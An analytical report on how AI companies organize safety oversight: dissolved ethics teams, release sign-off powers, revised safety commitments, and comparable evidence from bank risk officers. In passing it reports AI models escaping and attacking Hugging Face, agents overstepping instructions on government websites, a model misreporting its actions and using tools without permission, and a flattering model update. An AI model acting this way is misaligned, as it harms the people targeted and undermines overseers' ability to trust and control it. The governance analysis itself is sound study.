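One of the team's last known recommendations concerned Bing Image Creator, which generates pictures from written descriptions. The team warned in a memo that the tool could imitate living artists closely enough to damage their income and Microsoft's reputation. It suggested blocking prompts that contained a living artist's name, or directing users who typed one to a marketplace for the artist's work. Former employees told Platformer that Microsoft had adopted neither idea before it began testing the tool in several countries. Microsoft said it had modified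 the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns.

Microsoft also said that over six years it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. That office remained, so the company had not abandoned central oversight. The former employees complained specifically that product teams often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and that the people who used to show them how were gone. Adding staff addresses that complaint only if some of the new people do the same work and have time for it.

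Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023, according to The Information. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said it would keep investing in safe and responsible AI, and that the former members would still support that work across the company. Reports of the split named no recommendation that Meta had rejected. Business Insider had reported earlier that the team, founded in 2019, had little autonomy and had to negotiate at length with other departments before acting.

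If that account is right, Meta's central team lacked independence, the main advantage of being central, and moving its members into product groups may have done little harm. It might even have got them into earlier meetings. The loss is easier to identify at Microsoft, where the team had produced a specific proposal that product managers might have preferred not to hear. In both cases the staff moved or lost their jobs while the company was hurrying to sell generative AI. At such a time, executives have equally good reasons to put expertise where the products are and to remove a source of delay.

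### The promise of 20 percent

In July 2023, OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to give its Superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then. The team, led by Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, was to find ways to ensure that AI systems more intelligent than people act in line with human values. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* notes that the team had four years to do so.

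Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune in May 2024 that OpenAI never gave the team the computing power it had promised. Several people familiar with the team told him that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for more chips, and that its allocation never came close to 20 percent. When Leike left that month, he wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI dissolved the team after its two leaders left, and said it was integrating the work more deeply into its other research.

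The wording of OpenAI's pledge made it hard to enforce. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing by July 2023, including everything it had contracted to use. A fifth of that is 20 units, or five a year for four years. If OpenAI used 200 units in the fourth year, the team's five would be 2.5 percent of the total, while someone who took "20 percent" to mean a fifth of the company's computing each year would have expected 40. Under the first reading, OpenAI could have kept its promise even as the team's share shrank every year. The company did not publish a schedule or a way to calculate the amount, so the team had no agreed figure to cite when executives turned down its requests.

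A firmer pledge would have specified the amount for each year and who had to approve an exception, and it would have let the team use its share without asking. When a team has to request chips for each experiment, the people who allocate them can refuse any request without announcing a change in company policy.

OpenAI later gave a similar-sounding figure for a different kind of safety work. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), it estimated that monitoring its models for dangerous behavior added roughly 20 percent to the cost of the computing being monitored. This spending grows automatically with the activity it covers, which protects it better than fixing it to a past quantity would. But it pays for monitoring existing models, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to study models that nobody had built yet.

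Many of the people also left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 16 of some 30 employees working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things people can, remained. He attributed the departures to people "individually giving up". The count is one critic's estimate and depends on whose work he counted as AGI safety. If it is roughly right, OpenAI lost nearly half of the staff whose expertise it had said it would integrate.

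### OpenAI's later reorganizations

OpenAI closed or rearranged several more teams over the next two years.

| Team | Date | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Staff moved to other teams, and the economists to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | February 2026 | Seven employees moved to other teams |
| Safety Systems | July 2026 | The team remained, under a vice president of research and safety |
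| Preparedness | End of July 2026 | Leaders for each type of risk, within existing teams; OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team |

Fortune reported in October 2024 that Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, had announced its closure and his own departure. The team had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the Mission Alignment team Superalignment's successor, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* says the company created it to promote its stated mission of making AGI benefit everyone. The team's head, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August 2026. These teams had different tasks, so counting their closures as repeated cuts to one safety team would exaggerate the pattern.

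The July 2026 change affected people who worked on the models themselves. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Chen told staff that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics cited by The Next Web said that a safety team inside research has less independence and power to delay a product.

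Chen's argument is strong for problems that arise during training, which are expensive to repair later. A safety team that first sees a model when it is finished has the same difficulty as ethics staff whom product teams consult just before release. An executive in charge of both research and safety also can't blame another department if a model turns out to be dangerous.

When research and safety report to the same executive, she can settle a serious dispute between them without anyone above her hearing about it. If they reported to different executives, the dispute would probably reach the chief executive, who would have to decide. The shared executive may settle it well, but the company depends on her to weigh her own research targets against a warning from safety staff, who may need her approval for their next promotion. A company could reduce this risk and keep most of the benefit of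 integration by giving the head of safety a separate route to the chief executive or to a board-level safety committee.

The Preparedness team had assessed whether OpenAI's models posed catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and had designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. Earlier that month the company had disclosed that its models had escaped and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the report and added OpenAI's denial a day later. A spokesperson said the team still existed, with leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks and AI self-improvement, "all reporting to Saachi Jain, our head of safety".

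Both accounts describe senior people in charge of separate risks, and Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job. They disagree about whether those people still make up a team. Constantin objected that no single team now had the whole picture, which matters if risks combine. A model that is good at hacking and also knows a lot about biology may be more dangerous than two specialists would judge separately. If Jain's staff regularly assess such combinations together, the objection is much weaker, whatever the group is called. If each leader reports on one subject and nobody compares the reports, OpenAI has lost that overall view, even if no one lost a job.

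Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the changes would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Some employees were less confident, and one source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" that the company was not paying enough attention. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *万亿IPO前夜的OpenAI* (2026), cites a Financial Times count of nearly six reorganizations at OpenAI that year. OpenAI replied that it worked at an extraordinary pace and was not afraid to change its structure. The safety teams were reorganized during a wider upheaval in which OpenAI also lost its chief revenue officer and other business executives, so a plan aimed specifically at safety is only one possible explanation.

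OpenAI still made costly decisions for the sake of safety after these changes. In August it said that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it intended to release next, and that its largest planned training run of that kind was still on hold. This suggests that safety staff kept some influence after the reorganization, but the evidence is limited. The models had just attacked another company, and executives under that much pressure might have stopped the training whatever their safety staff advised. OpenAI didn't say who had recommended the pause or whether anyone had opposed it. By October the company was in a new dispute, over its dismissal of three safety researchers.

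### The departure of OpenAI's only ethicist

Chloé Bakalar joined OpenAI as its head of ethics in August 2025 and left in July 2026 without a public announcement. She had spent six years at Meta, where she was chief ethicist. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 (*OpenAI's head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*) that her work at OpenAI covered ethical approaches to building models, people's interactions with AI and the debate over machine consciousness. A person familiar with her role told the newspaper that she had been the company's only dedicated ethicist and that OpenAI had not replaced her.

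Bakalar declined to comment, and nobody has publicly explained her departure. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) quotes an anonymous source who described that summer's departures as an overdue clearing out of underperforming leaders. The source was describing a large group that included the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer, so the remark doesn't explain why Bakalar left. Her leaving soon after several safety leaders does not prove that she shared their reasons, or that those leaders had reasons in common.

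OpenAI responded that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams built it into their models. Bakalar had made a similar argument at a conference, where she called ethics everyone's responsibility and said that no AI developer should depend on one person as its "moral centre". OpenAI's response was therefore more than an excuse invented after she left. One ethicist in a company of thousands could not have examined every model, and sending her every moral question would have been a poor way to organize the company.

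But Bakalar also described herself as "someone whose job it is to lead this work". She was arguing that colleagues shouldn't leave ethics to the specialist, which is compatible with having one. Companies similarly say that security is everyone's responsibility but still employ a head of security to notice when it is being neglected.

Working time is the easiest thing to check. Suppose an ethicist who works 40 hours a week leaves, and the company asks ten researchers to spend four hours a week each on the same questions. The total is still 40 hours, and the researchers know the models better. But if seven of them stop to meet a deadline, 12 hours remain, and the company doesn't announce the change. OpenAI could show that the work had survived by naming the people responsible and the time reserved for it, and by counting that work in their performance reviews.

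Which subjects the teams work on matters as much as how many hours they spend. Research teams have practical reasons to keep working on honesty and harmful output, because failures there make the product worse. They have less reason to study machine consciousness, or whether users are becoming too attached to a chatbot they enjoy. If each of Bakalar's subjects now has an identifiable team that has produced work on it, spreading the work may well have strengthened it. But if work continues only on the subjects that help the product, OpenAI has kept only the ethics work its researchers would have done anyway.

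The strongest evidence would come from the company's decisions. An outside assessor could compare the year before the change with the year after, looking at how many ethical objections staff raised, how early they raised them, and how often the company accepted one that delayed its work or cost it money. Earlier objections and more acceptances of this kind would favor OpenAI's account. A fall in the number of objections would prove little, because there might have been fewer problems or staff might have missed them or kept quiet. The assessor could therefore give the teams a few realistic cases with known ethical problems and see whether anyone noticed and who had the authority to act. The assessor would also need to check where researchers can take an objection that their manager has rejected.

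None of this information is public. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* points out that outsiders don't know how often a launch changed because an employee raised a concern. OpenAI was more specific about catastrophic risk than about ethics. When reporters asked about Preparedness, it listed the subjects and named the executive in charge, so someone could later check whether that executive had enough people and authority. It gave neither detail for ethics. Several research teams may be doing the ethics work, as OpenAI says, but an employee with an ethical objection would not learn from that answer whom to call.

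## Who can stop a release: review boards, sign-off and safety committees

Large AI companies have written rules that set out who recommends whether to release a model, who decides, who can overrule the decision and who is only told about it. Safety staff usually recommend, and the chief executive or a small group of executives decides. An objection is most likely to stop a release if the company needs the objector's approval or must answer the objection first.

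### Who holds which power

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who else hears about it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (sensitive uses) | Office of Responsible AI, with Aether's advice on hard cases | Product and business leaders, under conditions the office sets | Senior leadership | The public, through totals and selected cases |
| Google (most capable models) | Safety and responsibility staff | Councils of senior managers | Top executives | Governments, for some serious risks |
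| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Board of directors | Employees who ask for a summary; the public, after major releases |
| Anthropic (rules of October 2024) | Staff who test the model and its safeguards | Chief executive and responsible scaling officer | Board of directors | Long-Term Benefit Trust |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) gives the plainest account of these powers. A Safety Advisory Group reviews whether a model could cause severe harm and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more testing or propose further safeguards. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". Leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks the chair, who makes final decisions within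 the group. A chief executive can therefore ignore the group's advice and replace its members when their terms end.

In May 2026 OpenAI added a rule against deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. The rule is in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and European law. That document refers readers to the older framework for details of who decides, and under the older framework the chief executive decides which risks to accept. The rule therefore does little to stop a chief executive who thinks a model's danger is acceptable, though it can stop a product team that wants to launch a dangerous model.

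OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision on a release. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information. Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who became the committee's chair in 2024, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could request a delay until the company had reduced a risk. He would not say whether it had ever done so.

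A committee that can only reverse a release decision has less power than one whose sign-off is required, because the release goes ahead if the committee is too busy or badly informed to act. A sign-off requirement would hold the release up until the committee approved it. Reversal also does little once a company has let people download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because users keep their copies.

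Anthropic created the post of responsible scaling officer for this job. Under the rules it adopted in October 2024, staff wrote one report on a new model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, and the officer and the chief executive both had to find the safeguards sufficient. This gave the officer sign-off authority, which OpenAI's advisory group lacks. But Jared Kaplan, who took over the post that month, was also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He had to judge models that his colleagues had built and that would raise the value of his stake in the company. Banks try to avoid this kind of conflict when they appoint risk officers.

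Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust cannot halt a launch, but it elects a majority of the company's directors. Its trustees hold no Anthropic stock, so the board should be less dependent on investors than an ordinary one. Trustees who objected to a launch would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and hope that the new directors overruled the chief executive. That could take months, while a launch may be days away. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in 2024 that outsiders could not tell how independent the trust was because Anthropic had not published how large that majority must be.

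Microsoft's best-documented review process covers sensitive uses of AI. Product teams must report these uses, and a specialist team in the Office of Responsible AI sorts the reports, investigates the serious cases and sets conditions for them. Microsoft said in 2024 that the team had received more than 900 submissions since 2019, about 300 of them in 2023. Generative AI accounted for nearly 70 percent of the 2023 cases, and for 77 percent of the cases the team consulted on in 2024. These figures don't show how many projects the team stopped. Microsoft has made some refusals public. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had declined to supply facial recognition for a California police agency's cars and body cameras.

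Google's arrangements for its most capable models are harder to follow. A 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* required senior managers to approve a response plan when a model neared a dangerous level of capability. It listed three councils that might do this, joined by "and/or". An employee who wanted to object could not tell from the document which council had to agree, or what would happen if two disagreed.

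Google is not unusual in this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the safety policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria and found it unclear at most of them who had the final decision or a veto. The median score for governance was 20 percent, although a company that copied the best practice of its peers on every point would have scored 75 percent. Only Anthropic described a post like an executive risk officer in detail, and seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors. The researchers graded only written commitments, and their standard is demanding because they work at SaferAI, which wants AI companies to manage risk as the aviation and nuclear power industries do.

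### Google's outside council

Google announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019, and dissolved it on April 4, before its first meeting. The council had eight members and was to meet four times that year to discuss topics such as facial recognition and fairness. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google said the council could not work as intended "in the current environment".

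A dispute over membership was the immediate cause of the council's closure, but the council's lack of power helps explain why it didn't survive the dispute. Google had not specified which products the council would see, what evidence it could demand or whether anyone had to respond to its advice, so employees could judge it only by its members. Those members were risking their reputations for Google, and none could tell critics that staying might stop a harmful product. Google lost little by closing the council because no launch needed its approval.

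Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether Meta should remove or restore particular posts, has also faced complaints about its members. But Meta has agreed to obey the board's rulings on individual posts, so closing it would break that promise and leave cases undecided. The board's recommendations about Meta's general policies do not bind the company.

The power to block products would not by itself have saved Google's council, and employees might have protested even harder against James. But it would have given Google a reason to agree on how to choose members before announcing their names. Even an advisory council can have some defined power if the company must bring certain cases to it, supply the evidence and reply in writing before going ahead.

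### Reviews that companies overrode or bypassed

Reviewers' advice may not reach the person who decides on a release. In March 2023 two reviewers in Google's responsible innovation group recommended against releasing Bard, its first public chatbot, because it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that the group's director, Jen Gennai, removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Gennai said that reviewers were not supposed to decide whether an experiment should proceed, and that she had corrected mistaken assumptions and added some risks to the document. Google released Bard that month.

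Gennai's account may be accurate, but even by that account, the people who examined the product could not advise against launching it. The person who removed their advice led the ethics group. OpenAI's rules partly protect employees against this by letting them request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation, which they can compare with the evidence they submitted, though OpenAI can withhold highly sensitive information.

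A company can also skip a required approval unless someone checks for it and has the authority to act when it is missing. Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board that was supposed to approve releases of OpenAI's most powerful models. Kevin Roose reported in The New York Times in 2024 that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India before the board approved it. Microsoft first denied this and later confirmed it. Keach Hagey reported in The Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Sam Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one.

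Time pressure can weaken a review. In 2024 OpenAI employees told The Washington Post that the company had squeezed safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week and planned the launch party before it had the results. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the schedule was stressful for staff.

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the same model even though some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly "off". The new version flattered users excessively, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company later said it had gone ahead despite the testers' concerns because users in a trial liked the update and its standard tests, which did not measure flattery, looked good. It called this the wrong decision and said that in future it would let such concerns block a launch even when the test results were good.

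### Releases and training runs that companies stopped

Committees have stopped projects when the company had fairly little to lose. In 2020 a financial firm asked Google's cloud computing business to help build an AI system for deciding whom to lend to. Reuters reported in 2021 that a committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project because the system might discriminate by race or gender. Staff advice apparently decided the matter, but lending discrimination is also illegal, and Google gave up only a deal it had not yet signed.

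OpenAI delayed an open-weight model, which anyone can download, twice in 2025, for more mixed reasons. Altman attributed the June delay to product quality, since an unexpected research result would make the model better. In July he wanted more safety tests because, as quoted in Samaa TV's *OpenAI shocks developers with surprise delay of open model*, "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". OpenAI then trained a version of the model to be as dangerous as possible, and the Safety Advisory Group concluded that it did not reach the company's "High" level of risk. OpenAI released the model in August. Safety concerns had delayed it by a few weeks, during which the company could keep selling its other models.

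In August 2026, tests suggested that OpenAI's next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, might be "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's framework. OpenAI slowed the release to test the model further. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating, which meant that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

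OpenAI began releasing the model two days later. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), a limited set of organizations got it first, paying customers were to follow within days, and only a small group of trusted testers could use its strongest hacking abilities. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared this with Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model. A company can restrict a release to act on part of a safety warning while still selling the product.

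The written rules probably helped safety staff here. A model at the Critical level needs stronger safeguards even during development, so once the staff testing the model had reported their results, executives could not continue as before without visibly breaking a published policy. But the finding was also hard to dismiss because OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems only weeks earlier, and any executive would have been nervous about a model that was better at hacking.

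The same attack contributed to OpenAI's pause in training that summer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. Experts told the magazine that the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost $4 million to $15 million, excluding the cost of delayed research. Helen Toner welcomed the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported her argument that companies need as much time as it takes to meet reasonable safety standards.

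The pause also led to a new stopping rule. OpenAI said that since August, a likely breach of a critical security boundary during training or testing has triggered an alert to the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Under this rule, the teams are expected to stop when in doubt, whereas the chief executive can go ahead with a release despite doubt. The rule is easier for OpenAI to accept because an alert may interrupt only a single experiment, which no customer is waiting for.

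On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching federal government websites. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, its second such halt in three months (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The timing suggests that the incidents and their disclosure mattered more than a routine staff recommendation. Lawmakers and technical experts were pressing AI companies to slow down, but the White House was not demanding a halt. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

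### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days later OpenAI called off the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, but *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two respects. It was not always honest about what it had or had not done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

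News reports differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, called it a delay, while Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, wrote that OpenAI would not release the model. Both descriptions are partly true. OpenAI gave up one version but planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model, so it kept much of its investment.

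This is the best public example of safety staff stopping a release at a cost to the company. The researchers had specific test results, and the head of safety systems defended the decision in public. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where a new flagship would have been most useful, was the next day. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that some users responded by promising to switch to Anthropic's models. The case is also evidence against the fear that safety staff would lose influence after OpenAI placed them under the same executive as research in July.

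Product quality may also have been a reason to hold the model back. A business that hands its accounts to an AI agent needs to know what the agent did, so a dishonest agent is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The safety and commercial explanations can't be fully separated for this model. Still, the model was more capable overall, and a company that cared only about sales might have released it with a warning and fixed it later.

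OpenAI also faced strong outside pressure. It had disclosed the incidents on government websites that Friday, and its president was due at a White House meeting on AI the day after the announcement. Altman had publicly called for a slowdown, and releasing a less obedient model that week would have made him look insincere. Jackson considered the theory that OpenAI wanted publicity, but noted signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. Most likely, staff provided the reason to stop and recent events made executives more willing to accept it. It is unknown whether OpenAI would have made the same choice in a quieter month.

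OpenAI's standard was partly relative, since Jain compared the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which was already on the market. On the day of the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Cancelling a model that nobody uses yet is easier than withdrawing one that customers rely on, so safety staff have much more influence before a release than after it. A poor model that passes review can also lower the standard for the next one.

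Jackson agreed with the decision but thought OpenAI should not have been the one to make it. OpenAI profits from having the best model on the market, and rivals further behind have even more reason to hurry. Jackson wants governments to assess models and decide whether companies may release them. A regulator would not share OpenAI's commercial interest, but it would probably still depend on the company's staff for early warnings, because they see a model's behavior months before anyone else.

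### Commitments that companies rewrote

Many safety policies promise that if a model reaches a certain level of danger, the company will have certain safeguards in place or will stop. Such a promise requires no sacrifice until a model gets close to that level. By then the company has spent a great deal on the model and can see what its competitors are doing.

OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to lower its own requirements if a rival releases a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere.

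Suppose, using invented figures, that OpenAI blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocks 60 percent. OpenAI could drop to 70 percent and still block more than its rival, and other companies with the same rule could follow. The least careful company would then influence the standard for everyone. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could weaken their standards together in this way. OpenAI's condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether the condition is met.

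OpenAI had also expected to update its framework before any of its models became Critical. It was still rewriting the document on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical under the old version. OpenAI said the changes it was making tightened the framework, with stronger monitoring and earlier safeguards, so rewriting a commitment does not always weaken it.

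Anthropic changed a more famous promise, made in 2023, to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections to a model, it narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft of the model by some employees. In February 2026 it replaced the policy with a version that dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now promises to delay development only if it believes that it leads the field and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

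Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors were "blazing ahead". The company argued that if one careful developer paused, the least careful ones would set the pace. It also said that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It replaced the old promise with a public list of safety goals and risk reports every three to six months. Outside experts would review some of the reports.

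Critics reply that competition was foreseeable in 2023, and that the promise was valuable because it would hold even when keeping it hurt the company. If every company continues because the others do, none of them will stop. Chris Painter of the evaluation firm METR told Time that he understood the change but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises too gradually for any single moment to cause alarm.

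Anthropic's argument is strongest for safeguards that it could not build, such as protection against the best state-sponsored hackers. It is weaker on the pause, which Anthropic could have carried out alone, whether or not it would have done any good. Before the revision, safety staff could argue that training had to stop because a required safeguard was missing. Now they have to convince executives that the danger is significant and that Anthropic is ahead of its rivals, and executives can dispute both points. The regular risk reports do help staff, by putting their evidence into a document that outsiders may read. Under Anthropic's rules, changes to the policy needed the board's approval, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and neither body prevented this one.

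Outsiders can judge a revision more easily if the company lists what it changed and why. In its 2025 list, OpenAI disclosed that it had moved the risk of AI persuasion out of the framework and given safety drills a lower priority. Stelling and colleagues found other revisions that weakened commitments without a clear justification. California now allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. The fine is small compared with the revenue from a leading model, but it gives company lawyers a reason to weaken commitments in the next version by replacing "will" with "may".

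## What independent risk staff achieve in banks and aircraft makers

Banks employ risk officers to check loans and trades that would earn their colleagues bonuses, and researchers have measured whether giving these officers more power reduces losses. Aircraft makers are a harder test of independence because some of their own employees approve designs on the government's behalf.

### Risk officers in the financial crisis

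Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk staff of 72 US bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together these held 78 percent of the assets in the US banking system at the end of 2007. Some banks might have appointed risk managers only to satisfy supervisors, so the score covered the officer's rank as well as the officer's existence. It had six parts:

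- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's, leaving out the officer's stock and options
- whether the board's risk committee included an independent director with experience in banking or finance
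- whether that committee met more often than the average one

A statistical method combined the six parts by giving more weight to those that tended to rise and fall together, so the researchers did not have to decide which mattered most. Rank varied much more than job titles. By 2008 every bank in the sample had a chief risk officer or an equivalent, but in 2009 the officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 percent of them.

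The main outcome was "tail risk", the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year. Banks with higher scores in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits during the crisis of 2007 and 2008. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index, a fairly ordinary gap, had about 11 percent less tail risk. Its return on assets was higher by 89 percent of the crisis average, but that average was so low that a modest difference is a large percentage of it. Ellul and Yerramilli advise great caution with both figures because the figures compare different banks in one unusual period.

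The longer record, from 1995 to 2010, gives a smaller and more believable estimate. The same difference in score was associated with 5 percent less tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13 percent less in comparisons of each bank with itself over time. With the 13 percent reduction, an average bank's shares would fall by about 4.1 percent on its worst days instead of 4.7 percent.

A cautious bank might take fewer risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, who would then wrongly get credit for the lower risk. There is some evidence of this. The banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk staff over the following decade, and they did not strengthen them more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes the effect of constant caution, but not of changes in caution. A bank may become more cautious one year, cut its risks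 and promote its risk officer at the same time.

To deal with that possibility, Ellul and Yerramilli predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk staff between 1998 and 2000. A change in one bank's attitude to risk in 2006 could not have affected that figure. Higher predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. The method would mislead if banks of a certain size shared something else that later protected them, so the result isn't conclusive. They think that powerful risk officers restrain banks and that cautious banks appoint such officers, and that the two effects are hard to separate.

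Two other findings matter for AI companies. During the crisis, fewer bad loans and lower tail risk were associated mainly with an experienced, active board committee, while higher profits were associated with higher relative pay for the risk officer. Banks with strong risk staff had better stock returns than others only during the crisis, so an executive who weakened the risk staff in ordinary years would have seen no warning in the share price.

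### Why appointing a risk officer is not enough

The risk officer's reporting line also mattered. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied 372 North American banks. Those whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better stock returns and profits in the crisis than other banks, and those whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did worse on both. Having a risk committee made no clear difference. Few of the banks gave the risk officer much standing, as only 49 had one on the executive board.

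After the financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded banks with at least $10 billion in assets to set up a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion to appoint a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to make these changes with banks that had already made them, before and after the law, and also compared banks just above the size thresholds with banks just below. It found no sign that the committees reduced risk, and weak evidence that the risk officers increased it.

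Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2023) later explained that too few banks were near the $50 billion threshold to run the second comparison for risk officers, so there is less evidence on officers than on committees. The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk* (2024), still reported no effect from either.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Ellul and Yerramilli measured how much standing the risk staff had, whereas Balasubramanyan and colleagues measured whether the required positions existed. A bank could obey the law by appointing an officer whom nobody had to listen to, which is the decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described. Alternatively, other parts of the law may have reduced risk at all the banks and hidden a small effect of the required positions.

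Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, compared banks that set up a risk committee voluntarily with banks that did so only because the law required it. The second group became no safer. The voluntary group had lower tail risk, although their share prices were more volatile overall, and those whose committees had more risk expertise also had fewer bad assets. The researchers also interviewed 14 committee chairs, who described active monitoring but said that tasks required by regulators used up much of their time. The complaint about required tasks is easier to believe than the claim of active monitoring, because chairs have an obvious reason to call their own committees active.

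Appointing a chief risk officer may even lead a bank to take more risk. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin (2017) studied why banks bought far more new and untested derivatives after many of them had appointed chief risk officers. They argue that the officers wanted the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives seemed to offer it. Pernell told the American Sociological Association that other managers may also have become less careful once someone else was responsible for risk. AI safety staff could also come to encourage risk-taking if executives valued them mainly for getting models through review.

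### Loans that need a second approval

The strongest evidence that sign-off authority works comes from a single large European bank. *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014) examined about 76,000 mortgage applications from 2008 to 2011. The bank paid loan officers according to how much they lent and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Loan officers could approve safer applications alone. About 11 percent went to a risk manager, who made the final decision, usually within a day or two.

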